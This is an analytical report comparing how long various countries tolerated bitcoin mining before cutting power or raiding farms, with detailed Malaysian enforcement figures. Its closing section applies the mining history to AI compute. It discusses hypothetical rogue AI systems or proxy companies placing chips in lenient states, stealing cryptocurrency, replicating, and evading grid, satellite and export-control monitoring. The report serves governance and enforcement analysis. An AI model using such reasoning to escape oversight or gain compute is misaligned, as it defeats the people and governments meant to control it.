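Other miners chose weaker hosts for reasons other than a shortage of American sites. By late November 2026, the owner of a good 2021 machine had to find an unusually cheap host or scrap the machine. Household miners in Irkutsk and Abkhazia relied on electricity tariffs below the cost of supply, and those who bypassed the meter relied on nobody checking, advantages they would not have had in Texas.

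BitFuFu turned to the United States after Kazakhstan, and three years later it looked for cheap electricity again in Ethiopia.

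## What miners paid for tolerance and how long it lasted

The table compares the main hosts. It gives the number of months from the first sign of large-scale mining to the first order that shut farms or cut off much of their power, so price rises do not count. A question mark means the evidence is limited.

| Host | What it offered | What miners paid | Months | Trigger | Losses | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
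| China | Cheap coal and hydropower, official neglect | Power bills; bribes unknown (?) | Several years (?) | Fear of financial risk | Weeks or months of income; cheap sales of machines | Hidden farms |
| Kazakhstan | Capped power prices, duty-free imports | Power bills; bribes or insider partners for unlicensed farms | 3 | Power shortage | Power for registered farms; 67,000 machines | Enegix, part-time; 78 licensed companies in 2026 |
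| Iran | Licences, very cheap power | A higher tariff; military partners (?) | 17 | Winter blackouts | Repeated shutdowns of licensed farms | Mostly unlicensed miners |
| Russia | Siberian hydropower, legal status from 2024 | Power bills and taxes; BitRiver's partnership with En+ | About 84 (?) | Regional shortages | Sites in the banned districts | Farms in open regions, small hidden farms |
| Abkhazia | Half-cent power | Often nothing; bribes (?) | Unclear | Winter shortages | Connections and some machines | Small hidden farms (?) |
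| Northern Kosovo | Unbilled power | Often nothing | Unclear | Plant failure, costly imports | Hundreds of machines | Unclear |
| Venezuela | Almost free power, licences from 2020 | Licences; payments to police (?) | 27–38 (?) | Arrest of the regulator's head | Power for all licensed farms | Farms with their own generators (?) |
| Ethiopia | Contracts for surplus hydropower | 3.2 cents per kWh | 24–37 | Drought | About three-quarters of contracted power | 31 companies, on reduced power |
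| Laos | Contracts for surplus hydropower | Power bills, a $500,000 licence, $1 million per 10 MW | 23 | Drought, unpaid bills | 350 of 500 MW by late 2025 | Some companies, at least to late 2025 |
| Paraguay | Surplus power from Itaipú | A dollar tariff that rose twice | No general cut-off | – | Higher bills | Most licensed farms |
| Angola | Surplus hydropower, no known contracts | Unknown | Unclear | Criminal ban, motive unclear (?) | $37 million of equipment at 25 sites | Some hidden farms |
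| United States | Courts, capital, payments for curtailment | About 4.5 cents per kWh | No national restriction | – | MineOne's sites | Nearly everyone |

The arrival dates are the weakest part of the comparison. Kazakhstan's three months start with the exodus from China, but counting from its first industrial farms in 2017 would give about four years. Venezuela's period starts with the licences, although people had mined there for years before that.

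Whether tolerance lasted long enough depended on how quickly a machine paid for itself. At the income of mid-July 2021, a $6,200 machine running on 5-cent power would have earned back its price in about eight and a half months. A year later, Riot's results implied mining income of about $7 a day for the same machine, and at that rate payback would have taken five years. A miner who arrived in Laos with the first licences therefore depended on a high bitcoin price at least as much as on the government's continued tolerance.

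Miners who paid more were not tolerated for longer. Lao licence holders faced some of the highest entry costs, and the state power company announced a cut-off 23 months after the programme began. Households in northern Kosovo paid nothing for electricity and kept receiving it for two years after the government banned mining.

### What ended tolerance

Ten of the twelve hosts shut farms or cut their power on a large scale, seven of them during a power shortage. The other three were China, Venezuela and Angola. It made little difference whether miners had caused the shortage. They were a main cause of Kazakhstan's but used little more than 1% of Iran's electricity, and both governments switched them off.

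A power shortage does not always lead to a crackdown. Texas paid Riot to stop mining during the heat wave of August 2023. Krasnodar ran short of power in the summer of 2024, but mining is still legal there. A column in The Edge Singapore describes Georgia's government as pleading with miners to shut down for a winter.

Shortages also stem partly from the low electricity prices that drew the miners. Where the state holds prices down, people use more electricity and power companies have less money for repairs. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, tracked shipments of mining machines from China and Hong Kong between 2018 and 2023. In a sample of 45 countries, imports surged mainly when bitcoin was expensive or machines were cheap, and the surges were larger in countries with cheap electricity and cool weather. A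 country with low electricity prices therefore tends to get its miners all at once, at the top of a price boom, which leaves the grid company no time to add capacity.

In the same data, worldwide shipments of machines fell from late 2022 along with the bitcoin price, so some of the miners who left Kazakhstan or Laos that year might have left even if those countries had stayed welcoming. The customs codes do not separate new machines from used ones, and part of the 2021 surge in shipments is probably used machines that miners moved out of China.

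The fall of a protector explains the shutdown in Venezuela, where licensed farms had to stop a week after police detained the regulator's head, but it explains much less elsewhere. Kazakhstan began rationing miners' power four months before Nazarbayev's circle lost its influence, and miners in Abkhazia outlasted two presidents. The farm at Rafsanjan closed while Hassan Rouhani, whose adviser had opened it, was still Iran's president, so even a patron who stays in office may be unable to keep miners supplied with power.

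Competition from better customers for electricity mattered mostly in the hydropower countries. Ethiopia earned about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour from exports, compared with the 3.2 cents miners had been paying, and Laos preferred to supply refineries and AI data centres. But new customers take years to connect, and both countries made deep cuts to miners' power when the rain failed. In the winter when miners in Kazakhstan, Iran and Kosovo lost their power, the governments wanted it for homes and existing factories rather than new customers.

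Foreign governments rarely closed a mining farm directly. BitRiver lost its American clients because of US sanctions in 2022, but Russia let the company keep operating. INTERPOL coordinated the raids in Angola more than a year after the country had made mining a crime. Abkhazia is the strongest case for outside pressure, because Russia first raised the price of its electricity and then suspended aid, though there is no sign that Russia intended to target miners.

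Several governments charged miners more, but the money did not prevent cut-offs, which suggests that governments wanted more than revenue. Iran quadrupled the tariff for licensed miners, Kazakhstan doubled its levy and Paraguay raised prices twice. Ethiopia's state power company withheld most of its miners' electricity during the 2026 drought, although the miners were its largest source of foreign currency.

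In the weaker states, tolerance usually ends when households notice a power shortage and officials can disconnect miners quickly without owing them compensation. Competing customers and the need for revenue affect the price miners pay, and the loss of a patron affects who gets named or raided. China doesn't fit this account, because its main motive was financial and it closed Sichuan's mining farms early in the rainy season, which brings abundant hydropower.

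### Licensed farms, insiders and hidden farms

In Iran and Kazakhstan, registered farms were the first to lose electricity, but they were more likely to keep their machines. In the large confiscations in Kazakhstan, Iran and Angola, the authorities took machines from farms they considered illegal.

Insiders fared better than other unlicensed owners. The four prominent Kazakhs whom investigators named in March 2022 lost their farms but kept their machines.

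Hidden farms could outlast both, but their owners risked extortion. In August 2022 Kazakh police announced the arrest of 23 suspected members of a gang in Talgar, in Almaty region, that extorted money from illegal miners and forced IT specialists to run underground farms, according to OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* (2022). One suspect was a serving soldier with a Kalashnikov. The gang allegedly made $300,000 to $500,000 a month. Earning that much from mining at Riot's July 2022 rate would have taken between 1,400 and 2,400 good machines with free electricity, drawing 4 to 7 MW, a load that somebody at the local power company should have noticed.

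Raids do not necessarily clear a place of hidden farms. Venezuelan authorities seized mining machines in Maracay in 2024 and found about 4,000 more there two years later, 11 days after the government reasserted its mining ban, according to Miller (2026) in *Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations*.

### Malaysia and the arithmetic of enforcement

Malaysia has published unusually detailed figures on the risks that hidden miners run. It has no specific law on mining, and the offence is stealing electricity, for example by tampering with the meter. In July 2026 the deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar Nasarah, gave parliament figures for seizures and arrests since 2022. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) gives rounded figures. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives his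 full count of 75,578 machines, 3,049 raids and 629 arrests up to May 2026, and notes that he was answering a question about why prosecutions were so rare. The authorities seized about 25 machines per raid and made roughly one arrest for every five raids.

The number of sites comes from a different ministry and a different period. In a written reply to the member of parliament Khoo Poay Tiong in November 2025, the energy ministry reported that miners had stolen power at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025). It put the loss to the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), at 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.11 billion, according to The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025)). The ministry's count averages about 200 sites a month, against fewer than 60 raids a month in the later period. Some raids may have covered several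 premises, so the gap between sites found and sites raided could be smaller than it looks.

On the ministry's figures, the average site took about 330,000 ringgit ($80,000) worth of electricity. The machines are worth far less. The Sun reports that in raids in Sepang, south of Kuala Lumpur, police seized 143 machines and other items worth a little over 171,600 ringgit, or about 1,200 ringgit per machine. The stolen power was worth 86,089 ringgit a month, or about 600 ringgit per machine. A miner there whose machines had run for more than two months could lose them all and, before any fine, still be better off than if he had paid for the electricity.

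The sites probably ran for much longer. If the average site had 25 machines and each used as much power as those in Sepang, the ministry's total implies that a site lasted about 22 months. The first licensed miners in Laos had about as long before their power company announced a cut-off.

Court penalties can add a good deal to the cost. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt forms panel to tackle electricity theft for Bitcoin mining* (2025) lists fines of 20,000 to 1 million ringgit and up to five years in prison for non-domestic offenders, and fines of 1,000 to 50,000 ringgit and up to a year in prison for households. In practice, fines can be modest. A court in Ipoh fined one person 20,000 ringgit in October 2022 for bypassing the meter to power a mining operation, according to the energy regulator's statement *Individu Didapati Bersalah Curi Elektrik bagi Aktiviti Perlombongan Bitcoin* (Suruhanjaya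 Tenaga, 2022). Investigators in Sepang thought a single site could make a profit of 15,000 to 20,000 ringgit a month.

Those arrested may not be the people who collect that profit. Police arrested four guards in Sepang. In July 2026, police in Johor arrested a manager and two technicians who looked after 71 machines at four premises, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

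The loss figures are rough. The total for Sepang since January, 516,534 ringgit, is exactly six times the monthly figure, so whoever calculated it apparently assumed the same load every month. In the northern state of Perlis, police seized 259 machines and put TNB's losses at 15.55 million ringgit, according to Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026). At the Sepang rate, those machines would have needed more than eight years to use that much electricity, or four if each drew twice the power. The national total could still be too low. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, pointed out in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) that it leaves out undiscovered sites and long-term damage to transformers and cables.

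To find farms sooner, TNB has built a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, according to Eng in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. The Perlis raids followed reports from the public about disrupted supply. A government committee was also due to consider banning mining, but a ban would do little to stop people who are already breaking the law. Earlier detection should do more, because on the Sepang figures, a farm that lasts less than two months loses more in machines than it saves on electricity.

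### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies at Harvard, proposed an explanation for why host governments turn on foreign investors, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how it works. The government offers good terms to a company that has not yet invested, because the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has built a mine or an oilfield, it can't take the investment away, and its assets become "hostages". The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or take the business over. Its view of the deal also tends to sour, especially if profits are larger than anyone expected, and local firms may learn to do the same work. By the 1990s Vernon put it more bluntly, saying that hosts start asking, "What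 have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

The theory fitted the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s well but applied poorly to manufacturers, because their investments were smaller and easier to move and their know-how was harder to copy. By 2004 most scholars of international business thought the model was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues wanted to keep it as a rare special case of continual bargaining, in which companies lobby over many policies and voters, unions and treaties also constrain governments.

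Bitcoin miners seem able to escape unfavorable policies by relocating. In the 1980s, oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program partly by moving their drilling rigs out of the country, and a container of ASIC mining machines is easier to move than a rig.

But a miner who moves his machines leaves the site and its grid connection behind, and these make up more of a farm's value as the machines age. CleanSpark paid $22.5 million for MineOne's 75 MW of sites in Wyoming, mainly for the grid connections. At that rate, a 30 MW site would be worth $9 million. The machines for a farm that size were worth $62 million in July 2021, so an owner who left then took most of the farm's value with him. At the price BitFuFu put on its machines in Ethiopia in 2026, the same number of machines would be worth $1.3 million, a seventh of the value of the Wyoming site. A site in Ethiopia may be worth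 less, but an owner is much more tied to it when his machines are old than when they were new.

Where foreign miners used hosting, as many did in Kazakhstan, the assets that could not be moved were mainly sites owned by local companies. The foreign clients could at least try to take their machines out of the country, but customs officers could stop them. Being able to move was therefore most useful to owners who left before the government had decided how to treat mining.

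Vernon's model fits price rises best. Paraguay raised its tariff after companies had built mining farms there, and two years later the head of its power utility said none had left. Ethiopia introduced a tariff that would nearly double miners' electricity price only after they were using more than a quarter of the country's power.

The sudden cut-offs were different because the governments mostly had no wish to own the farms. They wanted the electricity, which they got back as soon as the machines stopped. The Canadian oil companies' threat to leave worked because the government wanted their investment, but the same threat is useless against a government that is short of power and would be glad to see the miners go. A representative of Ethiopia's miners warned that the revenue could vanish "overnight", but the power company proved willing to accept that loss.

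Local allies may still help. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, received nothing. The four Kazakh insiders got a deal similar to Kennecott's, but smaller.

Eden and colleagues also list giving the government a stake as a way to make a bargain last. Kazakhstan's strategic mining rules give the state a share of the coins, but that share is probably too small to protect a mining farm during a winter power shortage.

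## What the episode shows about AI computing in lenient jurisdictions

Kazakhstan, Laos and Paraguay all cut miners' electricity or charged them more for it, and all three are now trying to attract AI data centres. A company that wanted to escape rules on AI, or an AI system acting through such a company, might therefore put its machines, as the miners did, in a country whose government would not interfere.

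### Who has raised the worry

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", moving to wherever rules are loosest, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning sceptically. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects that severe limits on access to AI models would send some demand to providers outside Western rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. It lists countries that stay outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside member countries as threats to the treaty.

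Other authors worry about the AI systems themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that copies itself onto "poorly monitored data centers" and offers advanced weapons technology to countries that could not otherwise get it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that such a system might steal cryptocurrency to raise money, as North Korea has, and keep copies of itself in scattered data centres. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts earning money and acquiring computing power as parts of autonomous replication. An AI without a body would also need people to import, install and repair its machines.

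Two recent papers on enforcing AI agreements mention mining. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites the discovery of mining farms in China, Kazakhstan, Iran, Russia and Malaysia as evidence that hidden computers can be found through their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list American mines among the large, steady loads that an inspector could mistake for an AI site. Neither paper uses mining as evidence of how an AI operator might win a government's tolerance. The idea that AI operators could do so the way miners did is an inference from the mining cases, and no AI operator is known to have tested it.

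### What the two businesses share

AI data centres and Bitcoin mines both need a great deal of electricity in one place, and soon. TheEnergyMag (2026) describes both in New York as "large, inflexible loads seeking rapid interconnection", although miners in Texas make money from being flexible. The owners of either can also be far away. *Who Owns the Stack* (TheEnergyMag, 2026) explains that owners of AI chips use hosting much as owners of ASIC miners do. Miners' partners sometimes knew little about who was behind the machines, as in the MineOne case, so a company secretly acting for an AI might not have stood out.

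An AI operator could also offer a host country the foreign currency that made miners welcome in Ethiopia and Iran, although little public evidence shows how much of the miners' money reached individual officials.

### What a 175 MW site could run

The Chinese company linked to the Rafsanjan farm in Iran advertised a 175 MW mine. The same connection could power many AI chips. Parshall estimates that an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 1 kilowatt in use, including its share of the server. Cooling adds 30% to 110%, so each chip needs 1.6 kilowatts at Parshall's working figure of 60%. The newer B200 needs about 2.3 kilowatts on the same assumptions, but one server with eight of them does the work of about 18 H100s.

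The prices are rougher. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The B200 column uses $400,000 per server, the average value of 30 AI servers that Malaysian customs seized, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Those servers may not have contained B200s. The mining column uses the July 2021 price of the good 2021 machine from the first section, excluding cooling.

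| 175 MW site | ASIC miners | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per machine or chip | 3 kW | 1.6 kW | 2.3 kW |
| Number | 58,000 | 109,000 | 76,000 |
| AI computing power, in H100s | None | 109,000 | 172,000 |
| Cost | $360 million | $3.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

A site of this size would be large but no longer exceptional. *AI Markets*, by the investment company Outlier Ventures, puts the average American data centre at 40 MW, while one former mining site in Texas has 600 MW set aside for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. The 109,000 H100s would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counted worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

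They could still train large models. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. With no downtime, 109,000 would finish it in four and a half months. If the site could draw only the 80 MW implied by the leaked Rafsanjan power bill, it would hold 50,000 H100s and take almost ten months. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of that size. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as their limit allows.

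Cheap electricity is a weaker reason to move AI chips than mining machines, because the chips cost far more relative to the power they use. At 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, Ethiopia's old price, the 175 MW site would save about $20 million a year compared with the 4.5 cents typical of American miners, or 0.6% of what the H100s cost. The move would make sense only if it raised the yearly risk of losing the chips by less than about one in 170. For a miner with new machines in July 2021, the equivalent figure was one in 18. A company that can operate lawfully in Texas therefore has little reason to take its AI chips to a weak state for cheaper electricity.

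A company that cannot operate lawfully elsewhere could afford to pay such a host very well. If the H100s last four years, they cost $2.3 million a day, while their electricity costs $210,000 a day at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total by only about 8%, whereas a few extra cents per kilowatt-hour would have shut down most miners in late 2026. But governments did not tolerate miners for longer when they paid more, and a government facing winter blackouts might switch off an AI site too.

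### Getting the chips and keeping them running

None of the ASIC miners that left China could have run AI models. They were much easier to get than AI chips, because manufacturers sold them freely. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need.

That concentration makes AI chips easier to track, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors often need to know where chips are before they can check how they are being used. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Those chips would be enough for nine sites like the example, but they could be scattered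 among thousands of ordinary owners.

The United States also controls who may buy advanced AI chips. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restated that companies headquartered in China need a licence for these chips even if their machines are elsewhere. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Miners fleeing China in 2021 faced no comparable barrier in Kazakhstan.

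A new American rule went further on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. They also need a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold, and they would draw only 1.2 MW.

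These controls can change, and they can be evaded. In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Two months later prosecutors charged three people over the alleged smuggling of at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). That sum is nearly three-quarters of the price of the H100s in the example.

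EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving transit points in South-East Asia and companies that appeared legitimate. Another case concerns 917 servers, which would fill about 7% of the example site if each held eight chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both governments have stepped up their own investigations.

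The smuggling cases show that determined buyers can obtain restricted chips in very large numbers. They are weaker evidence for the worry about lenient hosts, because the alleged destination was China, a powerful state with a large AI industry. None involves a big AI site in a weak state.

Such a site would also be harder to run than a mining farm. Mining machines work independently, but chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so operators usually put them in one building with very fast connections. The most efficient designs need liquid cooling. Parshall also expects about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or 19 a day for 109,000 H100s. The host would have to admit spare parts and skilled technicians for as long as the site operated.

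### Mining sites that now serve AI

Mining sites can be converted to AI even though the mining machines cannot. American mining companies had land, substations and grid connections just as AI companies were running short of them. Axios' *AI operators could literally follow Bitcoin miners to power sources* (2024), which anticipated the move, quotes Pierre Rochard, then head of research at Riot, as saying that ordinary data centres used less than a fifth as much power per square foot as mines. He expected AI facilities to fall in between, so miners already had experience with dense loads and, in some cases, liquid cooling.

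*Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) reports that miners were earning a third of their revenue from AI by November 2026. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, plans to stop mining by 31 December. CleanSpark, which bought MineOne's sites in Wyoming, has signed an AI lease worth $6.6 billion, according to *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (Prism MarketView, 2026). In June the data centre developer AiOnX agreed to pay $500 million for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets and convert its sites, according to *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026).

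*Bitcoin Miners Are Turning Into AI Landlords* (South, 2026) notes that the tenants include the largest cloud companies and leading AI laboratories. They want long leases and dependable power, and these companies are based in the United States, where courts can enforce a lease. Prism MarketView names BitFuFu, whose purchase in Ethiopia is unfinished, as one of the few companies still concentrating on mining. So far, the move from mining to AI has favoured the strongest host, as the later stages of the mining migration did.

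Regulators could still miss a conversion elsewhere. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, points out that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not expect mines to become AI data centres. A mining licence might not cover what else the owner can run. Kazakhstan's strategic mining rules are a partial exception because they require mining machines of a minimum speed.

### Whether other governments would interfere

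Most of the governments that shut down miners were dealing with problems at home. Other governments had little reason to care whether a mining farm in Laos or Ethiopia kept running. The United States did sanction BitRiver, but as part of a campaign against Russia. Schwartz (2024), in *Move over, TikTok*, asked whether Chinese-owned mines were a security threat, but those mines were in the United States.

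AI computing already gets more attention than Bitcoin mining. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, countries that stayed outside would first face export controls. If a government or company were found to be working towards superintelligence, members could use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then disrupt the project by other means.

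A host country could hardly claim not to know about a 175 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect AI facilities above about 10 MW. Satellite monitoring does not require the host's permission, but monitoring power use depends on the local authorities. Parshall notes that the utilities that caught miners and cannabis growers were nearly always looking for stolen power or for businesses on a household tariff. A utility has no such reason to investigate a large customer who pays on time, so a regulator would have to ask it to.

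Governments that know about a site may still be unable to close it. Sanctions would be a weak threat to a host government already under heavy sanctions, and a powerful ally could protect it, as Russia protected BitRiver's business at home. The treaty's approach assumes that the United States and China would act together, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. While the two remain rivals, a small state might seek support from one against the other.

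### Closer precedents than mining

Chinese companies' use of data centres in South-East Asia resembles the AI worry more closely than mining does. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that these companies could not freely import the best chips into China, so they rented machines in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models. The host countries welcomed the business, but the United States moved to restrict it. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the November rule as an attempt to close a loophole. It is too early to know whether the rule will work, but the case shows that foreign AI customers can find hosts, and that a government which controls the supply of chips can pressure those hosts even when there is no power shortage.

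The Prince Group is a better precedent for buying protection, because foreign governments had strong reasons to stop its alleged scam compounds. If American prosecutors are right about the bribes, the protection lasted for years. It failed when powerful countries pursued the group, and Cambodia handed over its founder within three months of the American charges.

Electricity theft by cannabis growers in British Columbia offers evidence about enforcement. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were stealing power at the peak, each using roughly as much as a cluster of 16 H100s. The provincial power company says it cut the theft by more than 80%. It had good equipment, police support and a financial reason to act, which a bribed utility in a lenient country would lack.

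Web hosting is a weaker comparison. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a prediction that strict British rules would drive hosting companies to move their servers abroad, but the prediction doesn't show that any of them moved. The same paper notes that the European Union's AI Act can apply to a provider anywhere if its system affects the European market, so moving computers abroad would not exempt a company from rules of this kind.

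### How long an AI operator would need

The same governments that readily let miners in then abruptly cracked down on them, so the episode offers evidence both for the fear of lenient hosts and for doubts about the danger.

Which of these matters more depends on the operator's goal. The example site could finish its 10²⁷-operation training run in four and a half months. Kazakhstan began rationing miners' power sooner than that, but Iran, Laos and Ethiopia waited 17 to 37 months. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy abroad before a raid, so seizing the chips afterwards would not undo the work. But the operator would first have to build the site, which could take longer than the training, whereas miners in 2021 could often use an existing warehouse.

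An AI that wanted to keep running indefinitely would be in a worse position. It would need a new host country every few years, and each move would expose billions of dollars' worth of chips to customs officers. Spreading the chips over several countries might not protect it, since Kazakhstan, Iran and Kosovo all cut off miners in the same winter.

A host government that could not buy AI chips might seize an AI site and run it instead of shutting it down. Few governments wanted a mining farm for themselves. Vernon's obsolescing bargain would then fit AI better than it fitted mining, because the operator would have placed valuable chips within the host's reach. The operator would lose control, but the machines might keep running, and other governments would have to deal with the host directly.
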